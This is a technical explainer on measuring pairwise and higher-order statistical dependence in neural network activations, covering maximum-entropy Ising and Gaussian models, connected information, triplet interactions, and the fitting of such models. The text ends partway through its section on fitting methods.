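# Pairwise and Higher-Order Statistical Structure in Neural Network Activations

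## What a pairwise description of a neural network says

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as an image or a passage of text, into an output by passing numbers through a series of layers. Training sets the network's weights, which determine how strongly each value in one layer affects the values in the next. Once the weights are fixed, each input determines a list of numbers at every layer, the activations of that layer's units. Recording one layer's activations for a hundred thousand inputs gives a cloud of points, one per input. Some combinations of values occur often, others rarely, and most never. A pairwise description summarises this cloud using only statistics of single units and pairs of units. Higher-order structure is any dependence among three or more units that the pairwise description misses.

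A unit here is whatever the analyst treats as one variable. The obvious choice is a neuron, which is a single entry in a layer. A unit can also be a direction in activation space (a fixed weighted sum of neurons), an attention head (a component that moves information between positions in a text), or a learned feature, such as a latent of a sparse autoencoder (SAE). An SAE is a second network that reconstructs activations from a large dictionary of latents, only a few of which are active at once. The activation distribution is the joint distribution of a set of activations over a stated set of inputs. The inputs are part of the definition because the same layer has different distributions over different inputs, such as news articles and computer code. Two units that rise and fall together on news articles may be unrelated on code.

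Four quantities recur in this subject. The mean of a unit is its average activation over the inputs. The covariance of two units is the average product of their deviations from their means. It is positive when the two tend to be high together and negative when one tends to be high while the other is low. Entropy measures how unpredictable a distribution is, in bits. Eight equally likely states have an entropy of 3 bits, because three yes-or-no questions can identify any one of them. The Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how poorly a model distribution approximates the true one, as the average number of extra bits needed to record true states with a code designed for the model. It is zero only when the two distributions are the same.

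### The two pairwise models

Infinitely many distributions share the same means and covariances but differ in how three or more units behave together. The standard choice among them is the one with the largest entropy, because any other would assume some regularity that nobody measured. *Statistical mechanics for networks of real neurons* (2024), a review by Leenoy Meshulam and William Bialek, derives the general form of this distribution, in which the probability of a state is the exponential of a weighted sum with one term for each average the analyst chose to match.

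For binary units, with sᵢ = +1 when unit i is active and −1 when it is not, matching all means and all pairwise averages gives

P(s) = exp( Σ hᵢsᵢ + Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ ) / Z

where the second sum counts each pair once. The field hᵢ biases unit i towards activity or silence. The coupling Jᵢⱼ favours agreement between units i and j when it is positive and disagreement when it is negative. Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Physicists know this formula as the Ising model, which they devised for magnets. If the analyst matches only the means, the couplings drop out and the units become independent.

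Continuous units lead to the multivariate Gaussian, the many-variable form of the bell curve. *A high-bias, low-variance introduction to Machine Learning for physicists* (2018) sets the two results side by side: fix the first and second moments, and the maximum-entropy model is a Gaussian for continuous variables and an Ising model for binary ones. The Gaussian density is proportional to

exp( −½ Σ Λᵢⱼ(xᵢ − μᵢ)(xⱼ − μⱼ) )

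where μᵢ is the mean of unit i, Λ is the inverse of the covariance matrix, and the sum runs over all i and j. The family resemblance is in the exponent. Both models contain terms for one unit and products of two, and neither contains a product of three.

Two units in a pairwise model can be correlated without being directly coupled, so a table of correlations doesn't show which units are coupled. For example, a model might have three binary units with all fields at zero, a coupling of 1 between units 1 and 2, another of 1 between units 2 and 3, and none between units 1 and 3. Units 1 and 2 then have a correlation of 0.76, and units 1 and 3 still have a correlation of 0.58 because both are coupled to unit 2.

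A pairwise model can still be complex. Bialek and Ranganathan (2007), in *Rediscovering the power of pairwise interactions*, point out that finding the lowest-energy state of a magnet with arbitrary pairwise interactions (here, the most probable state of an Ising model) is NP-complete, so nobody knows a fast general method for doing it. A pairwise model can have large groups of units that switch on together and many competing preferred states, but it cannot have a dependence that exists only at the level of the group.

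### A dependence that no pair shows

Parity is the clearest example of such a dependence. Suppose three units take only the values +1 and −1, and their product is always +1. Any two of them then determine the third, which is +1 if they agree and −1 if they differ. Four of the eight combinations of values satisfy this rule, and we assume each of the four occurs on a quarter of the inputs.

| s₁ | s₂ | s₃ | True probability | Pairwise model |
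|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1 | 1/4 | 1/8 |
| +1 | −1 | −1 | 1/4 | 1/8 |
| −1 | +1 | −1 | 1/4 | 1/8 |
| −1 | −1 | +1 | 1/4 | 1/8 |
| +1 | +1 | −1 | 0 | 1/8 |
| +1 | −1 | +1 | 0 | 1/8 |
| −1 | +1 | +1 | 0 | 1/8 |
| −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 1/8 |

Each of the three units is +1 in two of the four permitted states, so its mean is zero. Each pair of units takes its four combinations equally often, so every pair correlation is also zero. A pairwise model fitted to these means and correlations therefore has no fields or couplings. It assigns equal probability to all eight states, which puts half of the probability on states that never occur. Its entropy is 3 bits, compared with 2 bits for the true distribution.

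The missing bit is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the true distribution and the pairwise model. It equals the total dependence among the units, or multi-information, which is the sum of their separate entropies minus their joint entropy, here 3 − 2 = 1 bit. The pairwise share, the fraction of the multi-information that the pairwise model captures, is therefore 0. More data would not raise it, because the true values of the six averages are zero.

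Adding a term K·s₁s₂s₃ to the exponent lets the model approximate the rule that the product s₁s₂s₃ is always +1. At K = 1 the product is +1 on 88% of inputs, and the model approaches the strict rule as K grows. The pair correlations remain zero for every value of K. The maximum-entropy method produces such terms when the model must also match triple averages. *Explosive neural networks via higher-order interactions in curved statistical manifolds* (2024) writes out this extension for third and higher orders.

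The order of a dependence depends on what the pair statistics leave undetermined, and the number of units a rule mentions is a poor guide to it. Schneidman, Still and colleagues show this in *Network information and connected correlations* by comparing logic gates. Their version of parity is the exclusive OR, whose output is on when exactly one of two random inputs is on. It has 1 bit of multi-information, all of it third-order. An AND gate, whose output is on only when both inputs are on, has 0.81 bits, and the pairwise model captures all of it. The pair statistics of AND require that the output is never on while an input is off, and that the output is on exactly as often as both inputs are on together. Only one distribution over three units satisfies both conditions. (Strictly, the Ising couplings have to grow without limit to push the probability of the forbidden states to zero.)

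A continuous version of parity shows that units can each be Gaussian without being jointly Gaussian. In it, x₁ and x₂ are independent zero-mean Gaussians, and x₃ has the magnitude of a third and whichever sign makes the product x₁x₂x₃ positive. Each unit is then Gaussian and any two are independent, but the points occupy only four of the eight sign combinations. The Gaussian with the same means and covariances fills all eight, so it again misses exactly 1 bit.

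### The price of going beyond pairs

If pairs can miss everything, the obvious remedy is to include triplets and larger groups from the start. The trouble is how many there are. A hundred binary units have 2¹⁰⁰ possible states, about 10³⁰, and *Statistical mechanics for networks of real neurons* notes that a large network could not visit all of its states in the age of the universe. A description that allowed every interaction would need nearly as many coefficients as there are states. Taken order by order, the count for 100 units starts like this:

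| Units in the group | Number of coefficients |
|---|---|
| 1 (fields) | 100 |
| 2 (pairs) | 4,950 |
| 3 (triplets) | 161,700 |
| 4 (quadruplets) | 3,921,225 |

A pairwise description of 100 units has 5,050 numbers to estimate. Including triplets multiplies that by 33. Each triplet coefficient is also harder to estimate than a pairwise one, at least when units are rarely active. If each unit is active on 1% of inputs, independently of the others, then a million inputs contain about 100 cases where a given pair is active together and about one where a given triplet is.

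A hundred units is also very few for a language model. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes an SAE for the language model Claude 3 Sonnet that recodes a stream of roughly 10,000 numbers into 34 million latents, around 100 of them active at a time. The original 10,000 numbers form about 50 million pairs and 167 billion triplets. The latents form some 580 trillion pairs, too many to model in full, so even a pairwise model would need some way of choosing which pairs to include.

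Besides being economical, a pairwise model is testable, because it has no parameters for triplets and each triple average it gives is therefore a prediction that can turn out false. The conference abstract *Recent progress in the statistical physics of real neural networks* reports that, for populations of about 100 nerve cells, such models predict around 100,000 triplet correlations within experimental error. A pairwise model of the parity units would fail this test, because it predicts a triple average of 0 and the measured value is 1.

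### Where the question came from, and what depends on it

The question took its present form in neuroscience. In *Weak pairwise correlations imply strongly correlated network states in a neural population* (2006), Schneidman, Berry and colleagues reported that pairwise models captured about 90% of the multi-information in groups of ten cells from the retina. This surprised people who had expected complicated combinations of cells to matter.

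Interpretability researchers try to work out what trained networks compute and how. If pairwise couplings are enough to describe the activation distribution, researchers can draw it as a graph, with units as nodes and couplings as links, and study the links one at a time. The parity units would appear as three nodes with no links, which correctly shows that no pair is dependent but misses the dependence among all three. Groups whose dependence can't be reduced to pairs would be a reason to choose different units of analysis, perhaps the group itself or a new variable computed from it.

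In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) recorded which SAE latents were on or off in Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model from Meta. They fitted a pairwise Ising model to these records and looked for clusters of latents with strong positive or negative couplings. The clusters matched concepts such as temperature and colour, with different latents covering different parts of a concept's range. They conclude that interpretability should treat geometric objects, as well as individual directions, as its basic units.

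That is an argument for studying groups, but it is not evidence of higher-order interactions, because a pairwise model can also enforce a rule on a whole group. Suppose seven latents stand for the days of the week and exactly one is on at a time. If nᵢ is 1 when latent i is on and 0 otherwise, a large penalty on (n₁ + … + n₇ − 1)² enforces this rule, and the square expands into only single-unit and pair terms.

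It helps to split the general question into three, because a study can answer one of them and leave the others untouched.

Any real system almost certainly has higher-order structure, if any departure from an exact pairwise description counts. Bialek and Ranganathan see no hope that a pairwise description is microscopically exact for neurons or proteins. *On Maximum Entropy and Inference* (2018) adds that there may be no reason to believe interactions come only in pairs, so analysts should infer the relevant statistics from the data. With enough inputs, a test will usually detect some departure from the pairwise description.

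Whether the structure a pairwise model misses is large enough to matter depends on the purpose of the analysis. *Spin glass models for a network of real neurons* (2009) describes its pairwise model as clearly not exact, but as capturing a large fraction of the correlation structure. The remaining fraction can still include what an analyst needs. For example, a layer might have 20 bits of multi-information, with 19 from pairs and one from an isolated parity triplet. Capturing 95% of the total is probably good enough for estimating how much the layer's units depend on each other overall. But the pairwise model predicts the third parity unit from the other two no better than chance, even though the true rule determines it exactly.

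Whether a description needs interactions depends on the choice of units. In the parity example, we can keep s₁ and s₂ and replace s₃ with the product s₁s₂s₃. This loses no information, since multiplying s₁, s₂ and the new unit gives back the old s₃. But the new unit is always +1 and the other two are independent, so a model with no interactions of any order describes the data exactly.

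## How the order of an interaction is defined and measured

The pairwise model is one of a series of models, each matching more of the data than the one before. For N binary units, P₁ is the maximum-entropy model that matches the average of each unit. P₂ also matches every pair average, P₃ adds every triplet average, and so on up to P_N, which matches all the averages and is therefore the true distribution. Their entropies are S₁, S₂, …, S_N.

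These entropies can only fall or stay the same as k increases. P₃ is the highest-entropy distribution that matches the single, pair and triplet averages. Every distribution that matches all three also matches the single and pair averages, so none can have higher entropy than P₂, the highest-entropy distribution that matches those two. The drop S₂ − S₃ therefore measures the extra regularity that triplet averages reveal beyond the single and pair averages. Schneidman and colleagues, in their paper on connected correlations, call the drop from S_{k−1} to S_k the connected information of order k.

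The drops add up to something familiar. In the sum (S₁ − S₂) + (S₂ − S₃) + … every intermediate entropy cancels, which leaves S₁ − S_N. Since P₁ treats the units as independent, S₁ is the sum of their separate entropies, and S₁ − S_N is the multi-information. The pairwise share follows directly:

pairwise share = (S₁ − S₂) / (S₁ − S_N)

The parity units of the previous section put all their dependence at order three. Most real groups would mix the orders, so here is a small mixed case. Three interchangeable units are each active on half of the inputs, with these probabilities:

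| Units active | Number of such states | True probability of each | P₂ | P₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 6/32 | 7/32 | 4/32 |
| one | 3 | 4/32 | 3/32 | 4/32 |
| two | 3 | 2/32 | 3/32 | 4/32 |
| three | 1 | 8/32 | 7/32 | 4/32 |

Any two of these units are active together on 10/32 of the inputs, both in the true distribution and in P₂. The entropies are S₁ = 3, S₂ = 2.880 and S₃ = 2.828 bits. The pairwise dependence is S₁ − S₂ = 0.120 bits and the triplet dependence is S₂ − S₃ = 0.052 bits, so pairs account for 70% of the total.

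The same share can be written with Kullback-Leibler divergences as 1 − D(P‖P₂)/D(P‖P₁), where P is the true distribution. *When Do Microcircuits Produce Beyond-Pairwise Correlations?* (Barreiro, Gjorgjieva and colleagues, 2010) uses this form for small simulated circuits of nerve cells. The two forms agree because the logarithm of P₂ is a sum of single-unit and pair terms whose averages are the same under P and P₂. The average code length for real data under a code built for P₂ is therefore S₂, and D(P‖P₂), the excess over the best possible code, is S₂ − S_N.

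The pairwise share can mislead when its denominator is small. Barreiro and colleagues found the lowest pairwise shares in circuits whose cells were nearly independent, where the pairwise model missed a large fraction of a very small amount of structure. They therefore ranked circuits by the number of bits the model missed and reported the share alongside. The same precaution makes sense for network activations, since a share of 40% could describe a layer with strong group structure or one with hardly any structure.

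### Two sets of coordinates

The entropy drops measure how much dependence each order contributes over the whole set of units, but not which groups of units are responsible. Identifying those groups requires the coefficients of the log-probability, and a reason to trust that a triplet's coefficient doesn't also reflect dependence within its pairs. *Information-Geometric Measure for Neural Spikes* (Nakahara and Amari, 2002) provides both for nerve cells, using a geometry of probability distributions that Shun-ichi Amari published in 2001.

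They code an active unit as 1 and a silent one as 0, and describe the same distribution in two ways. The first list consists of averages, written η (eta). For three units, η₁ is the probability that unit 1 is active, η₁₂ the probability that units 1 and 2 are both active, and η₁₂₃ the probability that all three are. The second list consists of the coefficients θ (theta) in the logarithm of the probability:

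ln p(x) = Σ θᵢxᵢ + Σ θᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ + θ₁₂₃x₁x₂x₃ − ψ

where ψ is a normalising constant. Each list has seven entries for three units and 2ᴺ − 1 for N units, and either one fixes the distribution completely, provided that every state has some probability above zero.

Each list is convenient for a different job. The η values come straight from counting. The θ values show whether a model is pairwise, since a pairwise model is one in which every θ above order two is zero. Comparing data with a pairwise model needs a bit of both, and Nakahara and Amari therefore mix them: they keep the averages η up to some order k and use the coefficients θ above it. With three units and k = 2, the mixed coordinates are

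(η₁, η₂, η₃, η₁₂, η₁₃, η₂₃ ; θ₁₂₃)

In these coordinates, setting θ₁₂₃ to zero while holding the six averages fixed turns the data distribution into P₂.

The mixture is useful because its two parts are orthogonal, meaning that small changes in them affect the log-probability in uncorrelated ways. A small change in the averages, with θ₁₂₃ held fixed, alters ln p only through single-unit and pair terms. A small change in θ₁₂₃, with the averages held fixed, moves probability between states without changing the average of any single-unit or pair term. The product of the two changes in ln p, averaged over the distribution, equals the amount by which the change in θ₁₂₃ shifts the average of a sum of single-unit and pair terms, so it is zero.

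Two practical consequences follow. One is a counterpart of Pythagoras' theorem, in which divergences play the role of squared lengths:

D(P‖P₁) = D(P‖P₂) + D(P₂‖P₁)

In the worked example, this gives 0.172 = 0.052 + 0.120. Repeating the step at every order splits the total into one contribution per order, each equal to the drop in entropy at that order. Nakahara and Amari start one step lower, from the distribution in which all states are equally likely, so their sum has an additional first-order term for units whose activity rate differs from one half. The other consequence is that, with plenty of data, the sampling error in θ₁₂₃ is uncorrelated with the errors in the single and pair averages, so overestimating how often two units are active together doesn't tend to raise or lower the estimated triplet interaction. Nakahara and Amari point out that, for pairs of cells, errors in the ordinary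 correlation coefficient can be correlated with errors in the activity rates.

The separation is limited because no coordinate system makes singles, pairs and triplets all orthogonal to one another, and θ₁₂ is not orthogonal to θ₁₂₃. When a triplet interaction is present, θ₁₂ no longer measures the pairwise dependence of units 1 and 2. In the worked example, θ₁₂ is −0.29 even though the two units have a correlation of +0.25.

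### What the triplet coefficient means

Solving the three-unit expansion for its last coefficient gives

θ₁₂₃ = ln [ p₁₁₁ p₁₀₀ p₀₁₀ p₀₀₁ / ( p₁₁₀ p₁₀₁ p₀₁₁ p₀₀₀ ) ]

where p₁₀₀ is the probability that only unit 1 is active, and so on. States with an odd number of active units are in the numerator and states with an even number are in the denominator. That looks arbitrary until one regroups the factors by the state of unit 3:

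θ₁₂₃ = ln [ p₁₁₁ p₀₀₁ / ( p₁₀₁ p₀₁₁ ) ] − ln [ p₁₁₀ p₀₀₀ / ( p₁₀₀ p₀₁₀ ) ]

Each bracket is an odds ratio, a standard measure of association between two yes-or-no variables that equals 1 when they are independent. The first bracket measures the association between units 1 and 2 when unit 3 is active, and the second measures it when unit 3 is silent. So θ₁₂₃ measures how much unit 3 changes the association between the other two. The formula is symmetric in the three units, so any of them can be chosen as the third.

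In the worked example, the odds ratio between units 1 and 2 is 8 when unit 3 is active, a strong positive association, and 0.75 when unit 3 is silent, a weak negative one. The third-order interaction is therefore θ₁₂₃ = ln(8/0.75) = 2.37. In the pairwise model, both odds ratios are 7/3. A pairwise model allows any strength of association between two units, but that strength must be the same whether the other units are active or silent.

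With more than three units, the formula compares the two conditions while every remaining unit is silent. This baseline is more natural for SAE latents, most of which are silent on any given input, than for units that are active half of the time. The complication at the end of the last section also applies to triplets, because θ₁₂₃ is a clean measure of triplet structure only if no interactions of order four or above involve the same units.

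A large third-order coefficient can accompany a small third-order contribution to the multi-information. The AND gate in the previous section has no third-order part, but Schneidman and colleagues found that some kinds of noise give it one, including noise that occasionally flips the output. If the output flips on 1% of inputs, the formula gives θ₁₂₃ = 9.2, almost four times the value in the worked example, yet the third-order part is 0.025 of 0.738 bits, or about 3% of the multi-information. The coefficient is large because it depends on ratios between probabilities, and the noisy gate has several states that are rare but not impossible. These states occur too rarely to add many bits. The coefficient might help an analyst find groups that behave unusually, but judging whether a pairwise description is adequate requires the contribution in bits.

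### Interaction, correlation, cumulant, synergy

Researchers use "higher-order" for at least four quantities, and a set of units can have some of them without the others. An interaction is a coefficient such as θ₁₂₃, while a triplet correlation is an observed pattern, such as three units being active together more often than independent units would be. Pairwise couplings alone can produce very strong triplet correlations, even when θ₁₂₃ is zero.

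Suppose three rarely active units have θᵢ = ln 0.01 for each unit, θᵢⱼ = ln 20 for each pair, and no triplet term. Relative to the silent state, a state with one active unit has weight 0.01, a state with two has 0.01² × 20 = 0.002, and the state with all three has 0.01³ × 20³ = 0.008. Each unit is active on about 2.1% of inputs, and all three are active together on 0.77%, about 800 times the rate for independent units. The model is still pairwise because it has no triplet term. Barreiro and colleagues give a quick check for three interchangeable units: the distribution is pairwise exactly when p₃/p₀ = (p₂/p₁)³, where p_k is the probability of one particular state with k active units. In this example, both sides equal 0.008.

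The effect grows quickly with the size of the group, because ten active units contain 45 pairs. If each pair's coupling multiplies the weight of a pattern by only 1.2, all 45 together multiply it by 1.2⁴⁵, or about 3,700. This is how weak pair correlations in the retina could produce large collective events. In one group of ten cells, Schneidman and colleagues recorded a pattern of five active cells about once a minute, whereas independent cells would have produced it once in three years. The pairwise model removed errors of that kind. Many units switching on together is therefore evidence against a pairwise model only if it happens more or less often than the fitted model predicts.

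A cumulant is a correlation with the contributions of lower orders subtracted, which resembles an interaction but is not the same quantity. For three units, the third cumulant is the average product of their deviations from their means. The fourth cumulant is the corresponding average for four units, minus products of their pairwise covariances. For example, suppose four units take values of ±1, units 1 and 2 always agree, units 3 and 4 always agree, and the two pairs are independent. The average of s₁s₂s₃s₄ is then 1, but the fourth cumulant is 0.

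Cumulants and interactions remove lower orders from different functions. Interactions are coefficients in the expansion of the logarithm of the probability. Cumulants are coefficients in the expansion of the logarithm of the average of exp(Σ tᵢxᵢ), in powers of the auxiliary numbers tᵢ. For a Gaussian, both expansions stop at order two, which is probably why the two ideas are so easy to confuse. For binary units, either third-order quantity can be zero when the other is not. The rarely active units above have θ₁₂₃ = 0 but a third cumulant of 0.007, which is large for units so seldom active, since dividing it by the product of their three standard deviations gives 2.4. If instead each unit is active on 25% of inputs, each pair on 10% and all three on 4.375%, the third cumulant is exactly zero and θ₁₂₃ is −0.92.

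Cumulants are still useful because one can compute them directly from data without fitting a model, and their behaviour under weighted sums is simple enough to follow through a network's layers. Rodríguez and Bárdossy, in *Modeling of Multivariate Interactions Through …*, propose joint cumulants as measures of interaction or as the parameters of a model. This usage is reasonable, but a distribution that is pairwise in the sense used here can have a "third-order interaction" in theirs.

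Synergy concerns what units reveal about a target. Schneidman and colleagues discuss a common measure of it, which takes the information that units 1 and 2 jointly give about unit 3 and subtracts what each gives alone. In the AND gate, each input carries 0.31 bits about the output and the two together carry 0.81 bits, so the synergy is 0.81 − 0.31 − 0.31 = 0.19 bits, even though the system's third-order interaction information is zero. When three units always agree, each gives a full bit about any other and a second one adds nothing, so the measure is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1 bit, which indicates redundancy.

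| Three units | Third-order part of multi-information (bits) | Third cumulant (units coded ±1) | Net synergy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| AND gate with random inputs | 0 | 0.5 | 0.19 |
| Units that always agree | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Worked example | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.04 |

Parity is an extreme case in every column, so it's useful as a first example but doesn't show how the quantities relate in general. The measure in the synergy column is the difference between synergy and redundancy, so equal amounts of the two cancel, and a value of zero doesn't mean that both are absent.

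### What changes when the values are recoded

The previous section coded units as −1 and +1, while Nakahara and Amari use 0 and 1. Converting is a matter of substituting x = (1 + s)/2 in the log-probability. The triplet term becomes

θ₁₂₃x₁x₂x₃ = (θ₁₂₃/8)(1 + s₁ + s₂ + s₃ + s₁s₂ + s₁s₃ + s₂s₃ + s₁s₂s₃)

In the ±1 coding, the highest coefficient shrinks by a factor of eight and also contributes to every lower-order coefficient. The coupling between units 1 and 2 becomes θ₁₂/4 + θ₁₂₃/8, which is +0.22 in the worked example, whereas θ₁₂ is −0.29. A nonzero triplet term can therefore make the same two units appear to attract each other in one coding and repel each other in the other.

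A log-probability with only single and pair terms in one coding has only single and pair terms in the other, so the set of pairwise models is the same under both conventions. The entropies S₁ to S_N and the pairwise share are also the same, because fixing how often units are active and how often pairs coincide is the same constraint whichever numbers stand for "active" and "silent". The sign of an individual coupling may still depend on the coding when there is a triplet term.

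For continuous activations, "matching the pairs" can mean two things. The connected informations of Schneidman and colleagues match the whole joint distribution of each pair, while a Gaussian matches only means and covariances. These are equivalent for binary units, because a binary pair has only four states and its means and covariance determine their probabilities. For continuous units they can differ greatly. For example, a Gaussian with the same means and covariances is a bad description of a layer of independent rectified units, which replace negative values with zero, because it gives considerable probability to negative values that never occur. A poor Gaussian fit is therefore not enough to establish higher-order interactions, because the misfit may come only from individual units or pairs being non-Gaussian.

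A common way around continuous values is to cut them at a threshold and record only whether each unit is above it. This changes the distribution in a way that recoding doesn't. Suppose three activations are jointly Gaussian with a correlation of 0.5 between each pair, and a unit counts as active when it is more than one standard deviation above its mean. Each unit is then active on 16% of inputs. The Gaussian has no triplet interaction, but the binary units do: θ₁₂₃ comes out at about −0.44. The probability of a binary pattern is the integral of the Gaussian over a region of activation space, and the logarithm of such an integral has no reason to contain only pair terms. (If the threshold sits exactly at the mean, the triplet term vanishes by symmetry, though with four or more units even-order terms can remain.)

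Statisticians call the result a dichotomized Gaussian. In *Near-Maximum Entropy Models for Binary Neural Representations of Natural Images*, Bethge and Berens compared it with the Ising model that has the same averages. With randomly chosen couplings, the entropies of the two differed by less than 0.002% for up to ten units. The difference stayed below 0.5% for up to twenty units, and they attributed the increase mostly to having too few samples. In the three-unit example, the pairwise share is also high, above 99%, even though θ₁₂₃ is nonzero. In small groups, then, thresholding creates higher-order interactions that a sensitive test could detect but that account for very little of the dependence.

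Barreiro and colleagues cite theoretical work in which departures from pairwise predictions are modest at moderate population sizes but can become severe as the number of units grows. A test on thousands of binarised activations could therefore report higher-order structure that comes from the thresholding. A sensible control would be to pass a matched Gaussian through the same threshold and measure how much of the effect reappears.

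Bethge and Berens also used the dichotomized Gaussian in place of the pairwise model on photographs, because it is easy to fit and sample even with a thousand units. They recorded whether each pixel was brighter or darker than the median. For patches of 4 × 4 pixels the model was nearly perfect. Its Jensen-Shannon divergence (a symmetric relative of the Kullback-Leibler divergence) from the real patches stayed below 0.015 bits, against 0.839 bits for independent pixels. For patches of 32 × 32 pixels, the real patches contained recognisable objects and the model's samples did not. Thresholding cannot explain this difference, because the model is itself a thresholded Gaussian. The photographs have higher-order structure of their own, which the 4 × 4 patches were too small to reveal.

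Thresholding can also erase dependence. If three independent zero-mean Gaussians are multiplied by the same random positive factor, drawn afresh for each input, their magnitudes tend to rise and fall together. Their signs remain independent, so thresholding at zero produces binary units with no dependence of any order. The interaction order found in on-off records of SAE latents therefore describes only which latents are active, and the strengths of the active ones could have quite different structure.

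### Interactions of all orders from one extra number

Everything so far has reached higher orders by adding terms, at the cost in coefficients that the previous section counted. One can instead keep the pairwise averages and change the entropy. *Explosive neural networks via higher-order interactions in curved statistical manifolds* replaces the usual entropy with Rényi's, a family of measures of unpredictability with an adjustable parameter γ:

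H_γ(P) = −(1/γ) ln Σ P(s)^(1+γ)

As γ approaches zero this becomes the ordinary entropy, and maximising it gives the Ising model again. For other values of γ, the distribution that maximises it under the same constraints is

P(s) ∝ [1 − γβE(s)]^(1/γ)

with zero probability wherever the bracket is negative. E(s) is the energy, a sum of single-unit and pair terms in which low values mark favoured states, and β is an inverse temperature, which is high when the units follow the energy closely and low when they behave almost at random. The higher orders become visible in the logarithm:

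ln P(s) = −βE − (γ/2)(βE)² − (γ²/3)(βE)³ − … + constant

Squaring a sum of pair terms produces products of up to four units, cubing it produces products of up to six, and the series continues. A curved network, as the paper calls a network built on this distribution, needs just one number more than an ordinary pairwise model, and has interactions of every order that its units allow. (Without single-unit terms in the energy, only the even orders appear.)

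Using so few parameters limits the method's flexibility, because the same couplings determine every higher-order coefficient. The method cannot capture parity, because the distribution with the largest Rényi entropy given the parity units' single and pair averages is again the uniform one, for any γ above −1. Whether a distribution counts as pairwise also depends on the choice of entropy. A distribution that follows from pair averages under one value of γ has higher-order interactions when we expand its ordinary logarithm.

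The paper's main results concern what curvature does to an associative memory, a network that stores patterns in its couplings and recovers a whole pattern from a partial or noisy one. The stored patterns set the couplings by the Hebbian rule, under which two units attract each other if they agree in most patterns and repel each other if they mostly differ. Each unit then updates at random, with a bias towards lower energy. In a curved network the strength of that bias depends on the current energy, through an effective inverse temperature

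β′ = β / (1 − γβE)

When γ is negative, β′ rises as the energy falls. As a network settles into a stored pattern, it therefore becomes less random, which makes it settle further.

With one stored pattern and very many units, this feedback reduces to two equations. If m is the overlap between the network's state and the pattern (0 for none, 1 for perfect recall) and γ′ is the curvature rescaled for the size of the network, then

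m = tanh(β′m), β′ = β / (1 + γ′m²/2)

For γ′ = −0.5, the overlap grows smoothly from zero once β passes 1, as in an ordinary memory network. For γ′ = −1.5, solving the equations shows that the network stays disordered until β reaches 1, then jumps to an overlap above 0.99. If β is then lowered, the pattern persists until β reaches about 0.62. Between those two values of β, both states are stable, and which one the network is in depends on its history. Expanding the equations for small m shows that the transition changes from smooth to abrupt at γ′ = −2/3. Physicists call such abrupt transitions explosive. The paper also reports that curvature can increase the number of patterns a network stores, or make their retrieval more robust.

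These results concern a model whose designers chose the energy, the curvature and the rule for the couplings. The network was not trained on a task, and the analysis doesn't fit the distribution to activations from a trained network. The paper notes mathematical relations between memories with higher-order interactions and the attention mechanism of transformers, the architecture behind current language models, but it calls the idea that such interactions explain the success of these systems a conjecture. The curved network shows that a model can include higher-order interactions without a large increase in the number of parameters. These results don't show whether γ would differ from zero for the activations of a trained layer, which is an empirical question.

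## How a pairwise model is fitted to activations and tested

To test a pairwise model on a trained layer, the analyst chooses units and inputs, runs the network with its weights fixed, and records one row of activations per input. The number of independent rows limits every later step, and it can be much smaller than the total number of rows. *Spin glass models for a network of real neurons* used 189,950 snapshots of 40 retinal cells, but snapshots taken close together in time resembled each other, so the effective number of independent snapshots was about 70,000. Neighbouring words in a document probably cause the same problem, so sampling a few positions from each of many documents is better than using every position from a few.

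The next decision is whether to binarise. SAE latents have a natural threshold, since most are exactly zero on most inputs, but neurons often don't. Thresholding can also create or erase dependence, as the previous section described. Chen, Randi and colleagues (2018), in *Searching for collective behavior in a small brain*, faced the same choice with a worm whose 302 nerve cells produce graded signals. They recorded the brightness of a fluorescent protein that responds to activity, and also bred control worms in which the protein did not respond. Brightness showed almost as much pairwise dependence in the control worms as in the real ones, partly because the animals wobbled. The rate of change of brightness didn't have this problem, so they coded each cell's brightness as rising, falling or flat, and set the cut-off so that nearly all pairwise dependence disappeared in the controls.

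For network activations, a simple control is to shuffle each unit's values across inputs, independently of the other units. This destroys all dependence between units, so any dependence that still appears is an artifact of the analysis. The control does not detect dependence caused by a nuisance variable that units share, such as a mixture of languages in the inputs, which only a better choice of inputs can remove.

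A finer coding keeps more of the signal but needs more parameters. With three states per cell, fully describing the dependence between two cells takes four numbers, compared with one for binary cells. Chen and colleagues found that a model matching the full table of joint probabilities for each pair overfitted their recordings, so for each pair they matched only the probability that both cells were in the same state.

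### Fitting the fields and couplings

For binary units, the fit has to find the fields h and couplings J at which the model's averages equal the measured ones. The direct method is Boltzmann learning, which *The Ising Model for Neural Data* (2009) writes as two update rules:

hᵢ ← hᵢ + η(⟨sᵢ⟩data − ⟨sᵢ⟩model)

Jᵢⱼ ← Jᵢⱼ + η(⟨sᵢsⱼ⟩data − ⟨sᵢsⱼ⟩model)

Angle brackets denote averages, and η is a small step size. The coupling between two units rises if they agree more often in the data than in the model, and falls if they agree less often. In the three-unit example of the previous section, each pair has a measured average of 0.25. The couplings start at J = 0, which gives a model average of 0, so all three rise until they reach 0.212, where the model's average is also 0.25 and the updates stop.

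Each bracket in the update rules is the slope of the log-likelihood, the average log-probability that the model gives to the recorded states. *Inverse statistical problems* (2017), a review of such methods, shows that this function has a single peak, so the starting point doesn't affect the answer. But the peak can lie at infinity. If two SAE latents are never active together in the sample, the fit lowers their coupling without end. The usual remedy is regularisation, which penalises large couplings. The analyst sets the strength of the penalty using held-out data.

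Fitting is slow mainly because the model's averages are sums over all 2ᴺ states and have to be recomputed at every step. *Spin glass models for a network of real neurons* used exact sums up to about 20 units. For 40 units, which have about 10¹² states, the study estimated the averages by Monte Carlo sampling. A common version of this method proposes flipping one unit at a time. It accepts every flip that makes the state more probable, and accepts other flips with a probability equal to the ratio of the new state's probability to the old one's. The constant Z cancels in that ratio. After many flips, the sampler visits states about as often as their probabilities under the model. The study also fitted synthetic networks of 120 units this way, but the fitting was slow. Strong couplings make sampling harder because the sampler can stay in one group of high-probability states for a very long time.

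Pseudolikelihood avoids the sum over states by predicting each unit from all the others. In an Ising model, the probability that unit i is active, given the rest, is

P(sᵢ = +1 | others) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2hᵢ − 2Σ Jᵢⱼsⱼ))

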